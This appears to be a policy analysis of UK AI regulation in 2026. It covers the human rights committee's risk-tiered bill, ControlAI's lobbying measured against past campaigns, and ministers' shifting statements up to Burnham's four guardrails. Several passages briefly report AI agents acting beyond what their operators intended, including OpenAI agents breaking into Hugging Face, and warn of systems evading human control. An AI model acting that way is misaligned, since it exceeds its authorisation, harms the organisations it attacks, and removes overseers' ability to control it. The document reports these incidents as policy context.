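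The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation" (Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*). Computer Weekly reported that regulators who gave evidence preferred a coordinating body to a single super-regulator. Holmes's AI Authority would be roughly such a coordinating body.

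### Risk tiers, bans and one oversight body

The committee rejected the regulators' preference in its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It concluded that the law puts responsibility on those who use AI systems and leaves their designers largely alone, and that people often can't challenge a decision because they don't know AI played a part in it. It asked for a bill with duties that grow with the risk:

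| Level of risk | What the bill would require |
|---|---|
| Low | Fewer and lighter duties, to spare small businesses |
| Significant effect on people | Disclosure of when and how an organisation uses AI |
| High risk to human rights | Official approval before anyone supplies or deploys the system |
| Incompatible with human rights | A ban, with the details settled after public consultation |

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, gives two examples for the last row: subliminal techniques, and the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data, such as face scans. Mondaq's summary of the report lists two more prohibitions that the committee recommended but left out of the press release. One covers emotional inference, in which software guesses what people feel. The other covers the development of very powerful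 systems, such as AGI and superintelligence, that may be able to evade human control.

A single independent body would enforce all this. It could test systems, block their launch, order companies to withdraw them and punish firms that ignored its codes of practice. It could also order a remedy for an individual without that person having to pay for a court case. The committee also wanted to give AISI statutory powers and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing. Parliament would have to decide how the two bodies divided the work.

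The lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warn in *AI & Human Rights* that the single body could lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and legal services. Sophie Sheldon of Simmons & Simmons, a firm that Holmes advises, told ITPro that pressure for a single law was growing whether or not ministers chose a single regulator.

In the government's first reaction, education minister Georgia Gould said AI created opportunities but that it was crucial for the government to respond to the risks, according to HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία*. The November deadline for the government's formal reply passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Sobel had already complained that the government showed no urgency, arguing that waiting in such a fast-moving sector means noticing the growing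 risks too late (TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*).

### How the wider laws differ from the promised frontier bill

| | Promised frontier bill, as Kyle described it | Holmes's bill | The committee's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have duties? | A few developers of the most powerful models | Businesses that develop or use AI | Everyone in the supply chain, according to role and risk |
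| For which harms? | Dangerous capabilities in new models | Unfair or hidden decisions, misuse of creative work, economy-wide risks | Discrimination, loss of privacy, lack of redress, loss of human control |
| Who would enforce it? | Undecided | Existing regulators, coordinated by an AI Authority | One statutory body, plus AISI for powerful models |
| Could officials block a release? | Not in Kyle's outline | Not in Holmes's outline | Yes |

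In a briefing for parliamentarians, ControlAI proposes that the promised frontier bill make AISI an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards on frontier models. Lord Tarassenko drafted a private member's bill to put AISI on a statutory footing, but it was not drawn in the Lords ballot. He told peers in June that, without that footing, a future government with a different view of AI could close the institute overnight.

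Only the committee's version would have covered both biased recruitment tools and unreleased models that can hack a power station. It is also the largest and slowest to draft, since it needs a new regulator and a consultation on the bans. A frontier law could be ready sooner, but a witness told the committee in autumn 2025 that ministers had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's" (UK Parliament). The witness expected it to do little about systems such as ChatGPT.

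### Extinction risk or present harms first

People who put extinction first argue that a council can scrap a biased system and pay compensation, but nobody can put things right after humanity has permanently lost control of AI. They say rules on recruitment software would still do good if they arrived two years late, while rules on superintelligence might be useless by then. Sobel, writing before he introduced his ban, cited Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientist, who has said that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet.

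The argument's weak point is the probability of extinction. If even a tiny chance of extinction outranked every certain harm, ministers would never deal with the certain ones, so campaigners have to show that the chance is more than remote. Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal for 30 years, who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told the June debate that talk of human extinction "may be an exaggeration". He worried more about breakdown or sabotage of electricity grids, satellite navigation and the internet, which could spread across the world. AISI has since made the danger harder to dismiss. In the letter that Burnham quoted on 30 November, its staff wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

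The case for putting present harms first is that they are certain and have identifiable victims, many of whom don't know what happened to them. Holmes says governments have declined to pass an economy-wide AI law for a decade. If ministers passed a narrow frontier law, they could claim to have regulated AI without helping the jobseeker or the benefit claimant. Narayan leaned this way in February, when he told the committee that the 2023 Bletchley Park summit had been a "very insular, elite conversation" about distant risks and welcomed a shift towards harms that people experience now. By the end of the year he was also worried about human extinction.

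People who put extinction risk first can reply, correctly, that equality and data protection law already apply to biased software, whereas no law lets anyone inspect a frontier model before its release. The Information Commissioner's evidence supports this. But a right to challenge a decision is of little use to people who don't know that a machine made it, and the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, as Chakrabarti reminded Narayan.

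Holmes cites an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator, and ControlAI's own survey also found support for regulation. These results don't show which harm people want a regulator to tackle first.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Tarassenko told the June debate that Anthropic saw a better than even chance of AI improving itself by 2028. If that forecast is right, a law that took as long as the Online Safety Act would arrive years too late, and it makes sense to pass a short frontier law first. Baroness Harding distrusts hurried legislation and thinks only a proper commission can build public trust. Campaigners on present harms object to leaving the wider law until later because it might never come.

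### Sobel's part in both

Sobel presented the committee's report six days after introducing his bill to ban superintelligence, and evidently saw the two as compatible. Other committee members also connect the two causes. Swayne, a Conservative, has signed ControlAI's campaign statement and sponsored the clause on last-resort powers. Alton quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on existential threats while chairing the inquiry, and said their warnings put its work in context (Alton (2025), in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*).

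The committee's report covers the danger of AI spreading beyond human control and cites OpenAI's July incident as evidence, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. One law could in principle serve both camps, because testing before release would help with both kinds of harm. The same inspector could look for discrimination and for hacking skills.

Calls for a wider AI law compete for attention with warnings about superintelligence. Sobel, the committee's chair, said the report was "fundamentally" about making sure that people know when AI is used in decisions that affect them, and his published statement did not mention superintelligence. Two days before the report came out, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for slower AI development. ITPro and LBC both ended their reports on the committee's findings with his warning that AI could soon take over the internet. LBC also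 quoted a Cabinet minister, Angela Rayner, but she was commenting on the companies' warnings, not the committee's proposals.

Neither of Sobel's two efforts used government time, so they can't show whether the causes compete for it. A backbencher can introduce a bill and publish a report within a week. Ministers planning a King's Speech have room for a few dozen bills, and might have to choose between a short frontier law and a wide one that takes years.

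## What effect the campaigns had on ministers

By 4 December 2026 ministers had introduced neither a short frontier law nor a wide one, but the campaigns could still have influenced them. Campaigners may meet ministers, draw their attention to a subject, change what they say they will do, or change the law, and success at one of these is poor evidence of success at another. For example, a company can meet ministers every week without changing their minds, and a minister may change position after a cyberattack without ever having met a campaigner.

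### Access to ministers

The best evidence on access to ministers comes from an assessment of ControlAI that lgonza and a co-author published on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026. It draws on the government's disclosures of ministers' meetings and the register of consultant lobbyists from October 2024 to December 2025.

| | AI industry and its supporters | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial meetings about AI, all departments | At least 530 | About 1 |
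| Ministerial meetings about AI at DSIT, then the lead department | 314 | 0 |
| Organisations with recorded access to ministers | More than 50 | 1 |

The authors disclose their close ties to ControlAI as a conflict of interest, and they conclude that donors should give it more money. Anyone can check the government's disclosures, but the authors decided which meetings were about AI and which visitors to class as industry.

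The two columns are not directly comparable, as the paper notes. AI companies mostly lobby ministers, while ControlAI chose to brief backbenchers and peers. It held more than 160 meetings with parliamentarians over roughly the same period, but the companies' total is unknown because MPs don't have to disclose such meetings. The table also compares a whole industry with one small group. Spread over 50 organisations, 530 meetings come to about ten each. Many of them may have had nothing to do with a frontier law, since meetings about a new data centre or hospital software also count as meetings about AI.

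DSIT's ministers heard far more about AI from companies than from charities, academics and campaigners. Google and its DeepMind subsidiary had 37 meetings at DSIT, while all the voices from outside industry together had 28. The paper also gives a ratio of 8.7 industry voices to one from outside, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures, since 314 divided by 28 is about 11. Ministers are supposed to meet the firms they may regulate, as the paper notes, so the imbalance doesn't prove that the companies got their way.

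The disclosures leave out meetings with special advisers, the political staff who work for ministers, so they may also miss some of ControlAI's access. ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office once, an achievement for a group that began with no contacts, but no minister took up the draft bill.

Companies also have access that lists of meetings would not show. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a job with Anthropic in 2026 while still chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calling the job a "global lobbying role" and complaining of a clear conflict of interest (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In late November, Andy Burnham phoned Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis for advice on AI.

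### How the Big Ask got a climate bill in 18 months

lgonza and the co-author also compared ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns, all of them well known and fairly successful.

| Campaign and launch year | Supporters | Time taken | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask, Friends of the Earth (2005) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Signed a motion for a climate law |
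| People's Pledge (2011) | 87 MPs | 12 months | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
| Zero Hour (2020) | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Joined a caucus with broad principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | About 50 MPs | 3 years | Signed open letters against net zero policies |
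| Results UK (1986) | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Joined cross-party groups it helps to run |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge (2025) | 1,152 councillors | 2 months | Signed an online pledge |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote (2023) | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Promised to vote with the climate in mind |
| ControlAI (2024) | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | Signed the campaign statement |

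The paper ranks ControlAI at or near the top for speed, but that ranking depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Only about 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs, and the People's Pledge recruited nearly twice as many MPs in less time. The Big Ask also gained more supporters a year, about 118 against ControlAI's 94. ControlAI did better on signatures per adviser, because it had about three people working on Parliament, while Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had 10 to 20. ControlAI also had a harder subject. Most people had heard of climate change in 2005, and Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch.

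The Big Ask is the most useful comparison because it also called for a new law and got one. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 with Radiohead's singer, Thom Yorke. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined the coalition. The Climate Change Bill appeared in the Queen's Speech 18 months after the launch and became law in November 2008.

ControlAI reached the same point in the spring of 2026. The King's Speech that May came 17 months after it reportedly began its cold outreach, and no frontier bill followed. ControlAI should have had an advantage, since Labour had already promised the law it was asking for.

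Signing a motion takes little effort, but 412 MPs, 64% of the total, signed the one for the climate bill. Ministers could see that the bill would pass and that they would look isolated if they opposed it. The Conservative leader, David Cameron, also backed the bill in 2006, which gave Labour a rival ready to take the credit. About 46 MPs can't put the same pressure on a government with a large majority. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails by May 2026, about a twentieth of the number of letters MPs received about the climate.

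Most of the eight campaigns never got a law, so ControlAI's lack of one after 16 months doesn't show that it was unusually ineffective. Its quick recruitment also doesn't show that a law is coming. The paper says it isn't yet known whether support in Parliament will turn into policy, and it calls the People's Pledge, which contributed to the EU referendum, a much bigger success than anything ControlAI has achieved.

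### Attention to AI risk in government

Ministers paid far more attention to AI risk at the end of 2026 than a year earlier. When Burnham became prime minister in July, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* He told MPs on 30 November that he "had to be persuaded" to give the AI minister a seat in Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had, LBC reports. In the same session he called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he took office, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

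The change began in the summer. On 4 September Onwurah asked Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. When Burnham faced questions about AI in the Commons five days later, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

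Campaigners had been working on the subject for two years by then. They had contributed to two Lords debates and persuaded more than 125 parliamentarians to sign the campaign statement, so when the incidents came, some MPs and peers already knew the arguments. Alex Sobel could introduce a bill on 8 September only because ControlAI had one ready. But there is little sign that their work reached the Cabinet before the summer. Burnham spent most of those two years as mayor of Greater Manchester, so ControlAI's briefings in Westminster would not have reached him.

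Richard Hermer was attorney general in Starmer's government for two years and spent more of that time on national security than on anything else. In a newspaper column, *When AI is subject to less regulation than your fridge*, he writes that people close to the technology had long warned about it, but that the subject caught on in public debate only after the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The column argues strongly for regulation, so he has no reason to play down the influence of the people who had been asking for it.

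The Commons business committee gave much the same explanation when it opened an inquiry into AI safety on 13 October. Its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), mentions testimony from whistle-blowers, resignations by safety experts and warnings from security officials. The first witnesses were former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What ministers said about a frontier law

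Starmer's ministers moved away from the promise while the campaigns were growing. In June 2025 the New Statesman's *Does the UK need an AI Act?* said that Starmer and Peter Kyle seemed to be copying the lighter American approach. The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that Starmer's ministers had begun work on compulsory testing of models before release, but that the work lapsed. If the report is right, they came closer to the promised frontier bill in private than their public answers suggested.

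The government's answers hardly varied. City AM reported that DSIT responded to ControlAI's campaign in December 2025 by saying existing rules already covered AI. The government said in a written answer on loss of control, published by Parallel Parliament, that it would legislate "where needed" and on evidence of serious gaps. Lord Leong and Baroness Lloyd told peers much the same in early 2026. Narayan kept the AI brief when Burnham replaced Starmer, so his statements are the best guide to whether the position changed.

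| Date in 2026 | Who | Position on a law for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Narayan, to the business committee | Prefers AISI's expertise to legal powers but doesn't rule them out |
| 7 September | Narayan, written statement | Lists guidance, spending and the cyber bill, and doesn't mention a frontier law |
| 23 September | Narayan, letter to the committee's chair | Keeps the "full range of potential interventions" under consideration |
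| September | Narayan, Labour conference | Won't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" |
| 12 October | Narayan, speech | Will legislate "wherever necessary" |
| 30 November | Burnham, Liaison Committee | Proposes four international guardrails |

Narayan gave his fullest reasons in July, in evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). The Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard asked him whether it was satisfactory that AISI couldn't force companies to hand over their models. Narayan answered that the aim was to examine models before release, and that as far as he knew no country outside the United States got access to them by law. He said Britain was the only other country that could examine the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that it had achieved this with "state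 capacity as the driver of the outcome rather than regulatory specification". He concluded that anyone who wanted to change the method had to show that the change would work better.

This is the strongest case a minister made against the promised frontier bill, because it relies on results rather than a general dislike of regulation. Maynard replied that AISI could give only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after compressed testing. Narayan disputed that AISI's access was inadequate but called it "very tenuous". Two months later it emerged that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, which removed the main fact supporting his argument.

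By then he was already responding to the incidents. In his written statement *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), he told MPs that AI agents had acted beyond what their operators intended in tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. He listed £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but announced no new duties for developers. He wrote that following existing best practice, along with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". That is a good reason to legislate, because some of the world's best-funded AI companies knew of these methods, or should have, and didn't use them, though ministers could also take it as a reason not to, since the right methods already exist.

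Burnham's government was at least undecided about what to do. On 16 September the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach. In his reply, Narayan (2026) denied having sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before and instead enclosed an article he had written for The Times.

Narayan claimed at Labour's conference that the UK had already in effect banned superintelligence. His reasons, Breese reports, were that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Training a model on other people's work without permission can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime. The owners would have to sue, and a developer that buys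 licences or uses its own material is free to train.

The other half of the argument is also weak, because a shortage of data centres isn't a ban and the government is trying to end the shortage. In July Narayan had boasted to MPs about obtaining 100,000 advanced AI chips and more than £28 billion of private investment for "AI growth zones", areas where the government speeds up planning and electricity connections for data centres.

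His claim suggests that the campaigns had some effect. Campaigners had made superintelligence a subject that a minister had to address, and he responded by saying that a ban already existed. But he was answering the demand for a ban, whereas Labour had promised rules for companies whose models people already use. Neither copyright nor a lack of electricity helps to keep that promise.

On 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Leong had already told peers in February that the government would "legislate where necessary", but Narayan's speech was more urgent. He said Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the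 Ada Lovelace Institute said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

Narayan opened the speech with the factory inspectors of 1833. He said earlier laws had failed to protect children in the mills because the state had no means of enforcing them, so institutions with expertise mattered as much as legislation. This history supports the campaigners' case for a law at least as well as it supports his argument, because an Act of Parliament created the inspectors and gave them the right to enter factories. AISI has more expertise than the first four inspectors had, but it has no right of entry.

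His view of the danger seems to have changed more than his policy. In July he called existential risk "a pretty low-probability scenario", and on 2 December he told Times Radio he was "incredibly worried" about extinction. But in July he had also described the dangers of advanced AI as the most important set of risks facing the country, so the change is smaller than the two quotations suggest. After expressing his worry in December, he went straight on to say that the long-term answer was to build the technology in Britain, LBC reports.

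### Burnham's appearance on 30 November

Burnham told the Liaison Committee at the start of the session that he had "something significant to say about AI" (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026), so he had planned the announcement before MPs questioned him. Sobel and Onwurah were on the committee that day.

Byrne began the exchange on AI, and he published a transcript as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He asked how the government would strengthen Britain's defences and deal with AI that was advancing faster than anyone could make it safe. Then he asked whether the leading companies would go along with Burnham's principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Neither question was about the promised frontier bill. Burnham didn't mention it either when he set out his four guardrails:

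- People control AI at every level, can tell when it is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- AI serves the public good, and the people who build it keep it away from those who would misuse it.

He presented these as the start of a conversation. They are principles for other countries to agree to, and he did not say that Britain would legislate for any of them first. The second and third are close to Kyle's plans for the frontier bill, and a British minister could propose both without waiting for the G20.

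The Prime Minister's Office announced several firmer commitments the same day. Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The "Manchester Compact" that Burnham wants other countries to sign would follow at the summit in November 2027. The recent Budget had set aside another £500 million for testing frontier models and for cyber defences. A committee chaired by the prime minister can settle disputes between departments, which matters for the frontier bill because it had lacked an obvious department since Burnham broke up DSIT. But the committee is also responsible for economic growth, and could just as well spend its time on that.

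### Changes to the law

Ministers have changed one bill because of AI incidents, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is not a frontier AI bill. Their October amendment should help them find out how such incidents happen. On 30 November they promised another amendment, which would commit them to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. They were responding directly to a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to take services offline three days earlier.

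Backbenchers may deserve some credit for the October amendment, which resembled their June clause on reporting incidents to AISI. But the Hugging Face attack happened between the two, and ministers cited the summer's incidents, not the clause. By then, ministers had also rejected the last-resort powers and Sobel's bill.

The nearest thing to the promised frontier bill came on 18 November from Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's protections, including no legal right to examine models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The bill would create a regulator, separate from AISI, that could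 demand independent checks, pause risky training and suspend services.

Seven of the committee's 11 members are Labour MPs, so ministers can't dismiss the proposal as an opposition attack. One of them, Chris Bloore, had sponsored Sobel's clause on last-resort powers. The government should reply by mid-January 2027, but the next session probably won't begin until late that year.

### Did ministers credit campaigners or borrow from them?

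Burnham told Byrne that the announcement came from AISI, from conversations with the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and from talks with other national leaders. He credited Rishi Sunak with setting up AISI and thanked Narayan for improving everyone's understanding. He also mentioned "lots of comment from various quarters", which may include campaigners, but he named none of them. In October Narayan had explained the public's concern by referring to "extraordinary predictions from both companies and employees" working on AI.

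Politicians don't always acknowledge the people who influenced them, especially people who accuse them of breaking a promise, so the content of the guardrails is better evidence of the campaigns' effect. The guardrails don't include a ban or the words "binding regulation", and Burnham attached no penalties to them. The promise to use AI for science and medicine resembles the campaign statement's praise for specialised AI, but Narayan had used much the same phrase in September, and ministers routinely use such phrases.

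The guardrail on independent experts is closest to what the companies were proposing. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that Amodei published an essay in November with principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators. Burnham, who spoke to him two days before the session, suggested that evaluators might be "embedded within the AI labs". Because Amodei's principles were for legislation, he was asking for more law on this point than the prime minister was.

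Byrne claims some credit for his committee, writing that its report set out many of the principles Burnham "picked up". The report and Burnham's principles overlap on transparency, incident reporting and independent checks. But Burnham left out the committee's proposed regulator with the power to stop a release, the part of its plan that would make companies comply.

If the campaigns influenced Burnham, it was most likely on the G20. Sobel had raised it in July, and the September letter asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency to seek an international agreement. Later that month he told Labour's conference that AI would be "centre stage" at the G20, with a new global code to follow. The timing fits, and the request was unusually specific. But a prime minister about to host the G20 had little need for campaigners to suggest the year's most prominent technology as a theme, particularly after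 Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park. Darren Jones had also asked for a treaty that month, and Burnham was probably more willing to listen to him because he was a former Cabinet Office minister. The letter may have made the decision easier but probably didn't cause it.

### The incidents, the insiders and the attack on the DWP

Several other things happened in the second half of 2026 that could explain Burnham's change without any campaign.

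The AI incidents are the most convincing explanation for the change between July and October. Ministers mentioned them repeatedly, the written statement of 7 September is almost entirely about them, and they were the kind of evidence the government had said it was waiting for. Before the summer, MPs who warned about losing control of AI had to rely on experiments and forecasts, but afterwards they could cite agents that had broken into real companies and, by early October, attacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

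The attack on the DWP became public just before Burnham's announcement, and commentators connected the two. Tom Ough argued in UnHerd that it had taken the attack and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI, The Week reports. The dates only partly support this. The attack was on Friday 27 November, Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on the Saturday, AISI's letter is dated the Sunday, and Burnham appeared before MPs on the Monday. But he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and Narayan had announced AISI's work on international standards on 12 October. The attack probably made the announcement more forceful and helped Burnham get people to listen, but the policy was already heading that way. Investigators had not established who was responsible. Burnham claimed that the attackers used AI tools, which is a different danger from AI escaping human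 control.

Burnham announced the policy a day after receiving AISI's letter, so the letter can't have been its origin. He told MPs he had taken "considerable advice" beforehand, and some of it must have come from the same scientists. The letter gave him a quotable warning that current safety techniques have serious limits, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". Ministers find such a warning easier to accept from their own staff than from a campaign group, so the most influential advocates of AI safety in Britain may have been civil servants.

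Warnings from inside the companies probably had a similar effect. Burnham said of the people running the companies that "even they are becoming worried that things are accelerating". ControlAI had relied on such warnings in its briefings since 2024, correctly expecting ministers to take them seriously. By November, though, Burnham could hear them directly from Amodei and no longer needed ControlAI to pass them on.

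Campaigners can still argue that their earlier work helped Parliament react faster to the incidents. This seems likely, because signatories wrote amendments, asked questions and sat on committees. An effect on ministers is harder to show. The government's position hardly moved under Starmer, when the campaigns were growing and few events competed with them for attention. It moved after July, when the news was full of rogue agents and resignations. ControlAI was campaigning in both periods, so its work alone can't explain the change.

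### Why Washington mattered

The incidents explain why ministers became more worried, but American opposition better explains why they still had no frontier bill. In September 2026 Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham must persuade Trump, or at least not antagonise him, if the Manchester Compact is to include the US, where most frontier models come from.

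Ministers also fear losing the access they already have to American models. The US government had stopped British access to the latest models from American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and reversed the ban after Narayan lobbied for it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. A minister who has just regained that access won't want a law that lets British inspectors demand the same models by right. However, AISI gives the government some bargaining power. The Associated Press puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's, so American officials have a reason to want AISI's results.

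The same episode weakens the case for caution. Britain lost access even though it had no frontier law for Washington to object to, so holding back had not protected it. A law that made testing a condition of sale would have given the companies a reason to argue for access on AISI's behalf. But it might also have delayed their releases in Britain, which ministers who want faster growth would find hard to defend.

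When a journalist asked Narayan in October whether British safeguards were futile without the United States, he said the government would act with its allies where they agreed and continue to act alone "where we need to go further to keep the British public safe". That leaves room for a frontier law that Washington doesn't want. In September, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* had found no movement on such a law under Burnham, and the commitments Burnham made in November didn't include one.
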